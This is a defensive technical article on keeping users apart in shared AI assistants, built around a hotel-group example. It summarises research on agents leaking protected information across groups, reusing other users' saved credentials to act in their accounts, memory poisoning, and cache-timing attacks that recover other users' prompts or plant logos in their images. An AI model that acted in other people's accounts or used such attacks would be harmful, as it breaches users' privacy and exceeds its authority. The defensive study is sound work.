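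An operator can often avoid that judgement by using boundaries already recorded in the software. The hotel group could keep a separate context for each hotel and use the staff member's sign-in to select the right one. Ben could still mislead colleagues at his own hotel, but his message would not reach the other 39 hotels.

Threads in a chat program are another ready-made boundary. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, runs the work for each thread in its own isolated environment. When someone mentions the agent partway through a thread, it receives the first message and earlier replies as context. That context would include a rule from earlier in the same thread but not one from another thread. The operator also has to check channel memory, which is a separate setting.

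When a group's membership changes, its old context may be wrong for the new members. Chen and colleagues found that agents disclosed protected information in 72.1% of cases after two communities merged and in 47.1% after someone left. They classified 795 security failures that followed such changes, and the most common kind, at 29.9%, was an agent continuing earlier work as if nothing had changed. If Ben moves to another hotel, the software should start him in that hotel's context without carrying over his old conversation.

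### Speaker labels enforced by software

Where people must share a context, the software can label each message with its sender. The label has to come from the sender's sign-in, since anyone can type a colleague's name.

Showing labels to the model may not be enough. Lin and colleagues gave an open model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, correct labels for who spoke each turn, whom they were addressing and whose request it was. Removing overlapping speech had already raised task success from 19.4% to 26.8%, and the labels added another 2.8 points. The model was weak and the tasks didn't involve tools. A stronger model might use labels better, but this result gives little reason to rely on labels alone.

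Instructions to respect boundaries are also unreliable. Chen and colleagues told two agent systems running the same model, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, to respect the boundaries between communities and avoid disclosing protected information. Disclosures fell from 82.7% to 58.7% of cases in OpenClaw but stayed at 96.2% in Hermes, which sometimes refused at first but disclosed the information after repeated requests.

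Labels are more useful when software acts on them. By default, anyone in a Slack channel with Claude Tag can address the agent, but customers can limit this to members of their own organisation. In a thread that an allowed member started, replies from restricted members still reach the model, marked as coming from people who aren't allowed to use it. According to Anthropic, the model can read these replies as context but doesn't act on them. This last step may still be a behavioural control, which works only if the model obeys the mark.

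OpenClaw has one setting for who may address the agent and another for whose quoted or earlier messages the model receives. By default, the model receives all such messages. An operator who restricts only who may address the agent may think that a stranger can't influence it, although the stranger's words still reach it whenever someone quotes them.

Software can also attach the requester's identity to each tool call and ignore the name the model supplies. This would have stopped the agent from opening the reservation as Avery when Cameron asked. It wouldn't stop Ben's rule about late check-out, because the colleague who requests the bill is correctly identified and has permission to change it. To stop that, the software would also need a record that the missing fee came from Ben.

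### Confirmation before a rule affects others

The software can store standing rules outside the conversation and record who wrote each one and whom it covers. A new rule would apply only to its author's requests until someone with authority over the other users approved it for them. Ben could set a rule for his own work, Ana could extend it to her twelve hotels, and only head office could apply it to all 40.

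Asking the affected colleague is a weaker check, because she may not know the policy and may approve whatever the agent proposes. It would at least help to show her that the bill had no late fee and that the reason was a rule from Ben. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should build that notice from the tool call and the stored rule. The messages in the MURMUR tests told the agent not to mention the rule to other users, so a summary by the agent could leave it out.

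Zhao and colleagues tested a related safeguard on OpenClaw with GPT-5.3-Codex. A filter looked for suspicious text in the input, and a second program checked each tool call before it ran and either allowed it, blocked it or sent it to a person for approval. No attack succeeded, including those from group chats. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, the second program sent 8 of 899 tool calls (0.89%) for approval and blocked one.

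Users could easily tolerate so few interruptions, but the researchers had written rules for the kinds of attack in their benchmark, and many everyday tools had no special rules. The researchers expect more interruptions when an agent handles more sensitive resources. Their checks look for dangerous actions, such as reading the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet. A hotel bill without a late fee looks routine, so such a check would probably allow it unless the check also compared the bill with the approved rules for that hotel.

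## Keeping stored memories and credentials with their owners

Separate conversations keep Ben's messages from staff at other hotels only if nothing from his conversation is shared outside it. If the assistant saves part of the conversation to a memory that all 40 hotels share, Ben's words can appear in a colleague's session weeks later, and they might include a rule about check-out fees or an account password.

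### How one user's note enters another user's session

After a session, the software behind an agent with long-term memory saves part of it as notes, often a few short facts that a language model has picked out. It stores each note with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. When someone makes a new request, the software computes an embedding for it, finds the notes with the most similar embeddings and adds the top few to the context.

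In a pooled memory, this search covers everyone's notes. Suppose Ben orders towels from a supplier's website and the assistant saves his hotel's login in a note. Dina, a receptionist at another hotel, later asks the assistant to order towels. The software retrieves Ben's note because it closely matches her request, and the assistant may then act as a confused deputy by placing her order on his hotel's account.

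The software can also change what a user said when it saves a note. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which saved notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. If Ben mentions that late check-out is free for one wedding party, the software might save only that late check-out is free.

Some people exploit shared memory deliberately. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a note that does harm when the agent retrieves it. The same survey covers MINJA, an attack that plants such notes through ordinary queries, without direct access to the memory. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, a 2025 paper, shows that an attacker can also use crafted prompts to get an agent to reveal stored notes. It suggests that separating memory by user and session would limit the damage.

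Contamination can happen without an attacker. Ben's note about towels was accurate and useful at his own hotel, and caused harm only when it was reused elsewhere. A filter that searches for malicious text would not flag it. Controls on whose notes may enter whose session can stop both accidental and deliberate contamination, because they don't depend on anyone's intentions.

### Contamination without an attacker

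Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured what they call unintentional cross-user contamination. It happens when an agent saves something that was valid for one user and reuses it in a way that makes a later user's result worse. To detect it, they gave the agent the same task with two versions of the shared memory:

Clean: f(u, x, R(S, u, x))

Contaminated: f(u, x, R(S⁺, u, x))

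Here u is the later user and x is her request. S is the shared memory before an earlier user's session, and S⁺ is the memory after the software saves that session. R retrieves the relevant part of the memory, and f is the agent. S and S⁺ differ only in the saved session, so the researchers could attribute a harmful change in the result to that session.

The researchers tested two kinds of shared memory, using GPT-4o throughout. The first was the memory of EHRAgent, which writes code to answer questions about hospital records. EHRAgent saves each question with some background knowledge and the code that answered it, and later reuses these entries as examples. They ran it on two medical datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second was the shared conversation history in MURMUR's Slack environment.

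The researchers wrote 34 harmless instructions, each suited to the person who gave it. They paired each one with up to three later tasks on a related subject and ran every pair three times. The agent could complete all the later tasks correctly without the earlier instruction.

The instructions fell into three types:

- Semantic contamination changes what the agent takes a term to mean. One user asked it to count microbiology cultures as lab tests for a dashboard, and the agent then included them when someone else asked for the most frequent lab tests.
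- Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes a result. One user wanted the number of hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who needed the exact number got "nonzero" instead of 1.
- Procedural contamination changes the steps the agent follows. On Slack, one user agreed that the agent should skip messages containing links when it measured activity. It then skipped them when another user wanted a ranking by total messages.

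The table gives the share of later runs that the earlier instruction changed. The last column shows the overall rate when the software cleaned each interaction before saving it.

| Dataset | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall | Overall with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 59.6% | 41% |
| eICU | 88.9% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack | 83.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 57.4% | 6% |

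The researchers chose instructions that could cause errors and matched them with susceptible tasks, so the overall rates of 57% to 71% measure how readily the agent reused an instruction when a related task came up, not how often this would happen in a real office. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

Users would have had trouble noticing many of the failures. On eICU, almost all of them were confident wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures produced no answer, which a user would at least notice.

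In the cleaning step, a language model rewrote each interaction to remove personal preferences, local definitions and one-off procedures. If it couldn't separate these from the reusable content, the software saved nothing. This worked well on Slack, where the shared memory held only text. EHRAgent also saved code, and the cleaning removed the description of a user's rule but often left the code that carried it out. For example, a note might no longer mention microbiology cultures while its database query still counted them.

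Some of these leftovers would be fairly easy to find. For example, a rounding rule may be a single function call, so an automated check could look for it. But procedural rules can affect the order of the steps and the structure of the whole program. Cleaning reduced procedural contamination only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU.

The effect of cleaning also depended on the database. Although the rules were similar, cleaning cut transformation contamination from 67% to 7% on eICU but only from 69% to 47% on MIMIC-III. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to MIMIC-III's more complex structure, which made it harder for the agent to write its own code and led it to copy saved code more often.

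The hotel group would face this problem if the assistant saved the code behind Ben's occupancy report and Ben had chosen to count cancelled bookings. Cleaning the accompanying text wouldn't remove that choice from the code. The assistant could instead save a cleaned description of the report and write new code each time, which Yang and colleagues suggest as a possible direction. That takes more work per request and gives up some of the benefit of a memory.

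### When a saved password reaches the wrong user

A saved password can let an agent act in someone else's account, a different risk from contaminated instructions, which spoil a result. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied how often this happens without an attacker. The study used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents can log in to and change the accounts of 99 users.

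Their audit separates three events. Exposure (E) means that another user's credential enters the model's context. Behaviour (B) means that the agent acts in that user's account, which the researchers detected by checking whose session each tool call used. State change (S) means that the victim's account data is different at the end of the run. The chance of a state change is the product of three rates:

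Pr[S] = Pr[E] × Pr[B | E] × Pr[S | B]

Pr[B | E] is the chance that the agent uses the credential once it has been exposed, and Pr[S | B] is the chance that this use changes the account. The formula assumes that the agent can enter another account only with a credential from its context, and that only a session in the victim's account can change the audited data. Both assumptions hold in AppWorld. In an app where users can edit each other's shared files, the formula would not count changes the agent made from the requester's own account.

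So and colleagues pooled notes on 763 past logins in one store and retrieved the five most relevant notes for each of 414 tasks. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, those notes included another user's credential. Exposure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 combinations of note style, search query, search method and number of notes, and only dividing the store by user eliminated it.

However, the agents rarely used other users' credentials. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash acted in another user's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 runs with notes that presented the logins as facts about the current user. In another test, a language model wrote the notes, and neither agent misused a credential in 60 runs, even though the retrieved notes included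 another user's password for 57 of the tasks.

An operator who measured only exposure would therefore greatly overestimate the harm. But zero misuses in 60 runs is consistent with a true misuse rate of nearly 5%, which would mean many wrong logins in a service that handles thousands of requests a day.

### The stress test

So and colleagues then created conditions in which they expected misuse. They gave the agent a memory of the user's credentials, but replaced the credential for a required app with another user's valid one. The memory presented every credential as a record from the user's previous sessions. The only warning was that the username didn't match the name of the person making the request.

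Seven models each attempted 35 tasks. When no owner was named in the records, each model used the wrong credential in 28 to 33 runs (80% to 94%). No model did so without memory. The table shows these results and the effect of different wording, in runs out of 35. The second column counts runs in which the agent changed the victim's account, and the others count runs in which the agent used it.

| Model | Record without owner | Victim's account changed, same record | Record with owner tag at the end | Narrative note without owner | Narrative note naming owner |
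|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 31 | 10 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 15 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 13 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 14 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

For Claude Sonnet 5 with the unlabelled record, the formula gives 1 × 31/35 × 15/31 = 15/35, or about 43%. The first factor is 1 because the researchers put the wrong credential into every run.

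The stress test can't estimate how often misuse happens in practice, because it measures what an agent does after exposure, in a situation that makes misuse likely. When the researchers included the user's own credential next to the wrong one, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and to 0 for Sonnet. With three wrong credentials instead of one, it fell from 31 to 10 for DeepSeek and to 3 for Sonnet. The memory also presented the wrong credential as the user's own, so an agent that used it was arguably following instructions.

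Still, a real system could come close to these conditions. For 79.5% of the required apps, every note retrieved from the pooled store belonged to someone else. When So and colleagues retrieved only the best match from that store and presented it as the user's record, DeepSeek misused it in 34 to 36 of 60 runs. Dina would be in a similar position if she had never ordered towels and the assistant retrieved only Ben's login.

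The app's own safeguards also matter. In a second environment, a simulated online shop, the retrieved notes included another customer's record for 86 of 115 tasks. This didn't increase access to other customers' data in the shop, where customers had to authenticate before the agent acted for them.

Checking whether the agent completed its task can miss this kind of misuse. In the AppWorld tests, 29 runs passed the official check even though the agent had used another person's account. In one run that passed all nine tests, DeepSeek bought the earbuds the user had asked for, but used the victim's account and saved card.

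An audit of account changes also misses some harm, because reading data doesn't change it. Most of the misuse of email accounts involved only reading the victim's mail. An operator should therefore log which account each tool call used and compare it with the person who made the request.

### Naming the owner in each note

The last two columns of the table compare notes that were identical except that only one version named the owner. In total, So and colleagues compared 305 pairs of runs, covering all seven models and a repeat with two of them on another 30 tasks. The models misused the notes in 92 runs without the owner's name and in 1 run with it. Nearly all the reduction came from DeepSeek, Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b, because the other three models rarely misused either version.

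With phone numbers as usernames, DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused notes in 17 of 35 runs when the owner wasn't named and in none when the owner was named. The effect therefore didn't depend on matching a name to a similar email address. Adding the owner's name only to the other user's credential worked as well as naming every owner.

The position of the owner's name seemed to matter. Tagging the end of the record with it eliminated misuse by Grok but made little difference to Sonnet or gpt-oss-120b. Putting the owner's name at the start of the record reduced misuse to 4 runs for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet. A general instruction to use only the requester's credentials was less effective, leaving 13 misuses for DeepSeek, 18 for GPT-5.4 and 25 for Sonnet.

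Naming a note's owner helps only if the agent also knows whom it is serving. AppWorld gives the requester's name before each task. Agents misused notes that named their owner in 9 of 95 runs without that line and in 1 of 390 runs with it. As with speaker labels, the software should take this name from the sign-in.

When the memory contained only the user's own credentials, agents with owner-named notes completed three to five fewer of the 35 tasks than agents without memory. The notes' narrative format, rather than the names, made the agents less likely to rely on stored passwords. Records that listed the owner first didn't have this effect.

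Labels also leave the password in the model's context, so they can influence how the agent uses it but can't prevent misuse. In 3 of 105 runs with owner-named notes, the agent first tried the requester's username with the other user's password. The login failed, but the agent had already sent the password to the service.

### How a wrong owner defeats the label

So and colleagues also tested labels that wrongly named the requester as the owner of someone else's credential. With narrative notes, DeepSeek used the credential in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. With the owner at the start of the record, DeepSeek used it in 32 runs and Sonnet in 30, about the same as with no label. Putting the owner first had worked well when the label was correct, but it was more dangerous than a narrative note when the label was wrong.

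Ordinary software bugs can cause such errors. *Entity-Collision*, a 2026 paper on agent memory, describes one in a system that used a language model to extract facts from users' notes. The software didn't copy the owner's name to the extracted facts, and it treated facts without an owner as shared system memory, so facts from one user's notes counted as shared. The developers found the bug before it affected any outside users and fixed it with one line of code that copied the owner from the original note.

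An access filter would also have let Alice's fact through, because filters rely on the same ownership record. Ordinary software should therefore set the owner from the authenticated session when it writes a note, and copy that owner to every fact or summary drawn from it. Guessing the owner later is unreliable. In So and colleagues' tests, a language model with a list of users identified the owner of 69% of unnamed notes, but failed on every note where the username was a phone number.

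Summaries that combine several people's notes have no single owner. The software would have to check every source before showing the summary to anyone, or avoid combining notes from different owners. Deletion is also easier when each summary covers fewer messages. The memory survey by Lin and colleagues describes a system that deletes every summary that drew on a deleted message. Deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of the derived notes when each summary covered a whole session, but only 3.8% when each covered four messages.

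A correct label doesn't prove that the user may act on a note either. When So and colleagues added an unverified claim of permission to a memory that named its owner, DeepSeek acted in that person's account in 9 of 10 runs and Sonnet in 8 of 10. Neither model did this without the claim.

### Controls before the model sees a note

The surest way to prevent misuse of a note is to keep it out of the model's context. *MemLeak* (2026), by Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues, tested three ways of doing this with simulated users: separate stores, a filter on ownership data, and an ownership check on the retrieved notes. It found that each could block the leaks, which, according to Lin and colleagues, occurred because a pooled search returned other users' notes.

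Giving each user a separate store is the simplest of these options to reason about, because a search run for Dina never covers Ben's notes. Like a separate conversation, a separate store can be a structural control. It also keeps one user's saved conventions from affecting another user's work.

Keeping memories separate prevents users from benefiting from each other's work. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of sharing with five simulated users who asked questions about news articles. When half of the questions overlapped, sharing memory reduced calls to the knowledge bases by up to 61% compared with separate memories, with similar accuracy. Every user in this test could access everything, so the reduction would probably be smaller where permissions differ.

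Giving each hotel its own store would recover some of the benefit, since Ben and his colleagues there could share what the assistant had learned about local suppliers. Ana would need access to all twelve stores, but each session should search only one. Each person would still need a separate store for personal passwords and preferences.

A filter at retrieval keeps all the notes in one store but searches only those the user may read. This makes selective sharing easier. Rezazadeh and colleagues divide notes into private and shared ones and record which agents and data sources contributed to each. Their condition for making a note available is:

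A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

A(m) is the set of agents that helped create note m, and A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may use at time t. R(m) is the set of data sources behind the note, and R(a, t) is the set that agent a, which is serving the user, may access at time t. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Ben couldn't see a note that a finance agent created from revenue data, because he isn't allowed to use that agent. The software checks current permissions at each retrieval, so a manager who lost access to the finance agent would also lose access to its old notes.

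This condition doesn't check whether a note is valid for the new user. If every receptionist may use the booking agent, Ben's rule about late check-out could pass the filter once the software marked it as shared. The researchers also used a language model to redact notes before saving them, and they acknowledge that the model may occasionally breach the policy. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a 2026 paper on a commercial memory service, treats outdated notes and unresolved contradictions as separate problems from unauthorised access. A filter therefore needs accurate data on who owns each note, where it applies and whether it is current.

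Developers also have to filter by the right identity. *memorywire*, a proposed 2026 standard for agent memory, puts the filter in the database query, so the model can't bypass it. But the filter uses the agent's identifier, so a caller with that identifier can retrieve everything stored under it. If the hotel group ran one assistant for all its staff under one identifier, this filter would treat Ben, Dina and Ana as the same owner.

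A system can check the returned notes after the search but before the model sees them. This can catch a mistake in the search, such as a query that omitted the filter, but used alone it may leave the user with few notes. When So and colleagues removed other users' notes from the search results, misuse by DeepSeek fell from 35 of 60 runs to none, but the agent had no notes left for 44 to 48 of the tasks because matches from other users had crowded out the requester's own. Searching only permitted notes avoids that problem, so the later check is more useful as a backup than as the main control.

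### Keeping passwords out of memory

Passwords are a special case because the agent can often get them elsewhere. In AppWorld, it could request the current user's password from a trusted service whenever it needed to log in. In the 500 runs without memory, the agent never ended up in another person's account.

Stored passwords also brought little benefit in those tests. DeepSeek completed 30 of 35 tasks without memory and 29 with tagged records of the user's own credentials. Sonnet completed 19 without memory and 17 with the records, and GPT-5.4 completed 20 and 18. Agents with stored passwords made fewer password requests but didn't complete more tasks. Going without stored passwords could be harder in a system that has no service to supply them on request, because the operator would have to build one or ask users to sign in again.

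The hotel group could keep the supplier passwords in a separate credential store that chooses the account based on which receptionist is signed in. Ideally, the software would log in to the supplier's site itself, so that the password never entered the model's context. When Dina ordered towels, the software would use her hotel's account, no matter which notes the assistant had retrieved.

Staff may still type passwords into a conversation, so the software that writes notes has to remove them before saving. It will probably miss some, especially in free text or saved code. If each user's notes are also stored separately, and the software misses a password that Ben typed, it could reappear in his own sessions but not in Dina's.

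## Preventing leaks through shared caches

Separate conversations and memories keep Ben's words out of Dina's context, but the servers that run the model may still reuse work from his requests when hers contain the same text. Her reply then arrives a little sooner, and someone who measures that difference can learn that another user recently sent that text.

### Why servers reuse earlier work

A language model has to process the whole context before it writes anything, and much of that context is repeated across requests. Every request to the hotel assistant opens with the same system prompt and tool definitions, and each new message in a conversation comes with all the earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, reusing the earlier processing can cut the wait for the first token by up to 80% and the cost of input by up to 90%.

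For each token, the model computes keys and values, two sets of numbers it uses when it processes later tokens. The server stores them in a key-value cache. Because a token's keys and values depend on every token before it, the server can reuse them only for a request that opens with exactly the same tokens, called the prefix. If Ben asks which rooms are free on Friday and Dina asks the same question about Sunday, the server can reuse everything up to the name of the day. If Dina starts her message with a different word, it can reuse only what comes before the message, such as the system prompt.

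### How a cache hit reveals another user's prompt

A request is a hit if the server finds its prefix in the cache, and a miss otherwise. An attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send the guess and time the first token of the reply. An early first token suggests that the guess was right, and the attacker can then extend it to recover more of the prompt. Database permissions don't prevent this, because the attacker only sends ordinary requests and observes the replies.

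The time difference isn't always large enough to measure. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the difference grew with the length of the prefix and the size of the model, and shrank on faster hardware. When the server was busy, waiting times hid it almost completely, so a service may leak more at quiet times, such as at night.

Some providers also report how many input tokens came from the cache and charge less for them, which can reveal a cache hit without any timing measurements. The order in which the server answers requests is another clue.

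### The attack in "I Know What You Asked"

In *I Know What You Asked*, a 2025 paper for the NDSS security conference, Wu, Zhang and colleagues used the order in which requests were served to recover other users' prompts. They attacked SGLang, open-source software for running language models, whose default scheduler served waiting requests with the longest cached prefix first. If an attacker sent several guesses at the next token, the correct one was served before the others. The attacker used a second language model to suggest likely tokens and repeated the process until the prompt was complete.

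The attacker had an ordinary account but knew how the scheduler worked and how the model split text into tokens. The researchers also gave the attacker a copy of the server's model, Llama2-13B, to generate guesses. The server ran on a single graphics processor (GPU) and kept earlier prompts in its cache until the memory was full.

One study tested 1,333 prompts under three conditions. Here, a template is the fixed part of a prompt, and the input is what the user adds.

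| What the attacker knew | Prompts recovered fully or partly | Average share of text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | 95% | 81% |
| The template | 99% | 99% |
| The user's input | 98% | 91% |

The first column of results is an average over three sets of prompts and includes partial recoveries. Without prior knowledge, the attack recovered 1,075 of the 1,333 prompts in full (81%). It fully recovered only 56 of 180 prompts (31%) from an online marketplace, because they contained emojis, typos and unusual formatting.

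Knowing the template greatly reduced the number of guesses the attack needed. With a template for a fitness plan, the attacker recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 guesses. This is a concern for shared assistants, where colleagues often use the same template and change only the details.

The success rates come from tests that favoured the attacker, with one simulated victim and no other traffic. In a separate test, the attack recovered shorter pieces of text when the server had more than 200 users, because other users' requests pushed the victim's prompt out of memory. Wu and colleagues ran all the tests on their own server. In a public cloud, an attacker's guess might reach a different machine from the one that holds the victim's prompt.

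### What providers have changed

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports tests of 17 commercial providers. The researchers detected caching at eight, and at seven they found a cache shared among all customers. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, they found sharing only within a customer's organisation. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, write that providers have since restricted sharing to a single account, such as an organisation, workspace or project. Anthropic has narrowed sharing from the organisation to the workspace, according to Pennas and colleagues.

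Operators who host their own model have to check this themselves. After a public vulnerability report, the developers of vLLM, another open-source server, added a setting that separates caches, but the software still shares one cache by default.

Giving each account its own cache doesn't separate the 40 hotels if they all use the group's account with the provider. Customers of a reseller can share a cache for the same reason. OpenAI lets developers give each customer or user a separate cache key, which it says helps prevent "cache-hit probing". The hotel group's software could set the key based on the staff member's sign-in, so that Ben's guesses would never match a cached prompt from Dina's hotel.

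OpenAI's newer models also reuse a prefix only if it has at least 1,024 tokens and ends at one of a few set points, such as the end of a message. An attacker would then have to guess a whole message correctly, which should make word-by-word recovery much harder. The attacker could still check whether someone had recently sent a particular known document.

In laboratory tests, researchers have also detected cache hits from the timing of unrelated requests waiting in the same queue. Sun and Xiao looked for the conditions that make this possible on the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using one model from each. They could not tell from the timing of their own requests whether another request sent at about the same time had a very long prompt or a short one. This suggests that an attacker on these services would have to time the guess itself.

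### Approximate caching in image generators

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. The early steps largely determine the layout. With approximate caching, the server saves partly finished images and starts from one of them when a similar prompt arrives. NIRVANA, a system from Adobe, can skip up to half of the steps this way. It reuses a saved image when the similarity between the two prompts' embeddings is above about 0.65, out of a maximum of 1.

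Sun, Jie and Liu (2025), in *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built a copy of NIRVANA on rented servers and filled it with real users' prompts from public datasets. They tested two image models, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, and found two signals that an ordinary user could observe:

- **Timing:** Skipping just 10% of the steps saved 0.92 seconds with FLUX and 0.48 seconds with Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers could detect this from more than 600 km away. A larger saving also meant that the new prompt was closer to the cached one.
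- **Image content:** Pictures that started from the same cached image tended to have similar layouts, so an attacker could work out which guesses had hit the same earlier prompt.

In one attack, two users who had no other way to communicate passed a message through the cache. The sender either left an unusual prompt there or didn't, and the receiver later checked for it. The receiver read the message with 97.8% accuracy on FLUX and 95.8% on Stable Diffusion 3. Using timing alone, accuracy was 94.6% and 90.8%, respectively. A prompt could stay in the cache for up to 44 hours, so the two users didn't have to be online at the same time.

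Another attack reconstructed other users' prompts. The reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.78 to the originals, compared with about 0.67 for a simpler method that used only timing. They captured the general subject better than the details, and included only 13% to 18% of the names and other specific entities. The attack required a median of 4,385 requests per recovered prompt, a volume that a provider could notice.

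The last attack added logos to other users' pictures. The researchers added logos to stolen prompts, placed 300 of the altered prompts in the cache, and then replayed a million real prompts. With FLUX, 3,646 of these hit an altered prompt, and 2,104 of the resulting pictures showed a logo that the user hadn't asked for. With Stable Diffusion 3, there were more hits (4,931) but fewer pictures with visible logos (1,360). Logos appeared in at most about 0.2% of all the pictures, but the attacker needed only ordinary access. These logos came from a stranger's request, whereas the room rate on Ben's poster came from his own assistant's context.

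Random delays would not be enough to stop these attacks, because an attacker can tell from the picture itself which cached work the server reused. Sun and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several similar cached prompts, filtering out logos and slowing down users who send suspiciously many requests, but they didn't test these defences. A separate image cache for each hotel would keep one hotel's prompts from affecting pictures at the others.

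### The cost of separate caches

Dividing a cache means that the servers process the same prefix several times. If all requests arrive before the cached work expires, the number of tokens they have to process is:

C = kP + nQ

Here k is the number of separate caches, P is the length of the shared prefix, n is the number of requests and Q is the number of new tokens in each request. Suppose each of the 40 hotels has five receptionists, who each send two requests. Every request has the same 3,000-token prefix and 1,000 new tokens.

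| Arrangement | Calculation | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| One cache for the group | 1 × 3,000 + 400 × 1,000 | 403,000 |
| One cache per hotel | 40 × 3,000 + 400 × 1,000 | 520,000 |
| One cache per receptionist | 200 × 3,000 + 400 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| No reuse | 400 × 3,000 + 400 × 1,000 | 1,600,000 |

Separate caches for the hotels would require 29% more computation than one cache for the group, but about two-thirds less than no caching. For most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input rate to write a prefix to the cache and a tenth of the normal rate to read it, so the input bill would rise by about 26%. A cache for each receptionist would also protect colleagues at the same hotel from each other, but would require about two and a half times as much computation as a single cache.

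Giving each account its own cache reduces server capacity more when accounts could otherwise reuse each other's work. In tests by Sun and Xiao, servers with separate caches handled 94.5% as many requests as servers with one shared cache when users mostly continued their own conversations, but 80.2% as many when many accounts used the same documents. Users may also wait longer. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that separating caches raised the median wait for the first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters.

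Turning off reuse altogether removes the leak but reduces server capacity more. In another test by Sun and Xiao, servers without reuse could handle only 62% to 71% as many requests while answering 90% of them within a set time.

### Sharing only public prefixes

The servers could share only prefixes that contain nothing private. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes SafeKV, which uses a classifier to identify sensitive text and keeps that text separate. SafeKV reduced the extra wait for the first token by up to 40.58% compared with full separation. However, private text that the classifier misses stays exposed.

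Pennas and colleagues avoid judging the text. Their system lets users share a prefix until a second user reuses it, then stops others from building on the first user's later text. Compared with separate caches for each user, it increased cache reuse by up to 70% and reduced latency by up to 30%. It doesn't stop an attacker whose first guess is right, and the researchers estimate that such guesses would expose an average of 3.24% of the prompts with private information in their datasets.

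An operator who writes the system prompt knows which text all users share. OpenAI lets developers mark where caching should end, so the hotel group could cache its instructions and tool definitions but none of its users' messages. This needs no classifier, but it loses the savings from reusing earlier messages in long conversations. In one of Sun and Xiao's workloads, 89% of the reusable tokens came from earlier in the same conversation. For a service like that, separate caches for each hotel would probably save more.

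Even a cache hit on public text can reveal other users' activity. If only one hotel uses a particular document, for example, a hit shows that someone there used it recently.

### Hiding the time difference

The server can also reuse the work but delay the reply, so that a hit looks like a miss. Delaying every reply would hide the difference but lose much of the speed gained from caching. Yan and Zhang therefore delay replies only after someone has tried many different continuations of the same sensitive prefix. This defends against attacks that recover a prompt piece by piece, which need many guesses, but it wouldn't stop someone who needs only one guess to confirm a suspicion.

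Sun and Xiao's defense also covers an attacker's first guess. Their system estimates when each reply would have been ready without another user's cached work and holds it until about then. An attacker's ability to detect a cache hit, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (certainty), fell from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. The servers still handled about 98% as many requests as with unprotected sharing, because they could work on other requests while a finished reply waited. The slowest tenth of replies started up to about a quarter of a second later.

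Only the server operator can install such a system, so a company that rents a model through an API has to rely on separate cache keys or limit what it caches. The system also has to hide cache hits in everything the client can see, not just response times. Sun and Xiao's system reports and bills a hidden hit as a miss, since an accurate count of cached tokens would reveal the hit despite the delay.

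## Stopping users from borrowing the model's higher privileges

Separate conversations, memories and caches keep Ben's data away from other users, but they don't limit what the assistant will do for him. Ben isn't allowed to approve refunds, but the assistant can issue them because managers such as Ana need it to.

### How a request gains the assistant's privileges

Vertical escalation through a tool takes three steps:

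1. Ben asks the assistant to refund a booking, perhaps adding that his manager has agreed.
2. The model selects the refund tool and fills in the booking number, the amount and the card to pay.
3. The payment system receives the call with the assistant's credential. The credential is genuine and the assistant's account may issue refunds, so the payment system sends the money.

The sign-in identifies Ben to the assistant's software, but in this design the software neither checks his permissions nor passes his name on. The operator could tell the model to refuse refund requests from receptionists, but Ben can keep rewording his request until this behavioural control fails.

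### Why access to a tool isn't permission for each call

An operator usually chooses an agent's tools before anyone has made a request. If one assistant serves the whole hotel group, its tools have to include everything the most senior user needs. A tool's presence on the list therefore means that the assistant may use it for someone in the company, but not necessarily for Ben.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls this kind of list a capability gate. Per-call authorisation separately checks whether this principal may make a particular call, with its particular values, in this session. Software often checks the format of the values as well, but that check can't catch an attacker's bank account number, which has the same format as anyone else's.

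Mellafe Zuvic looked for per-call authorisation in the public source code of three products. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let developers limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in a call against an authorisation policy before running it.

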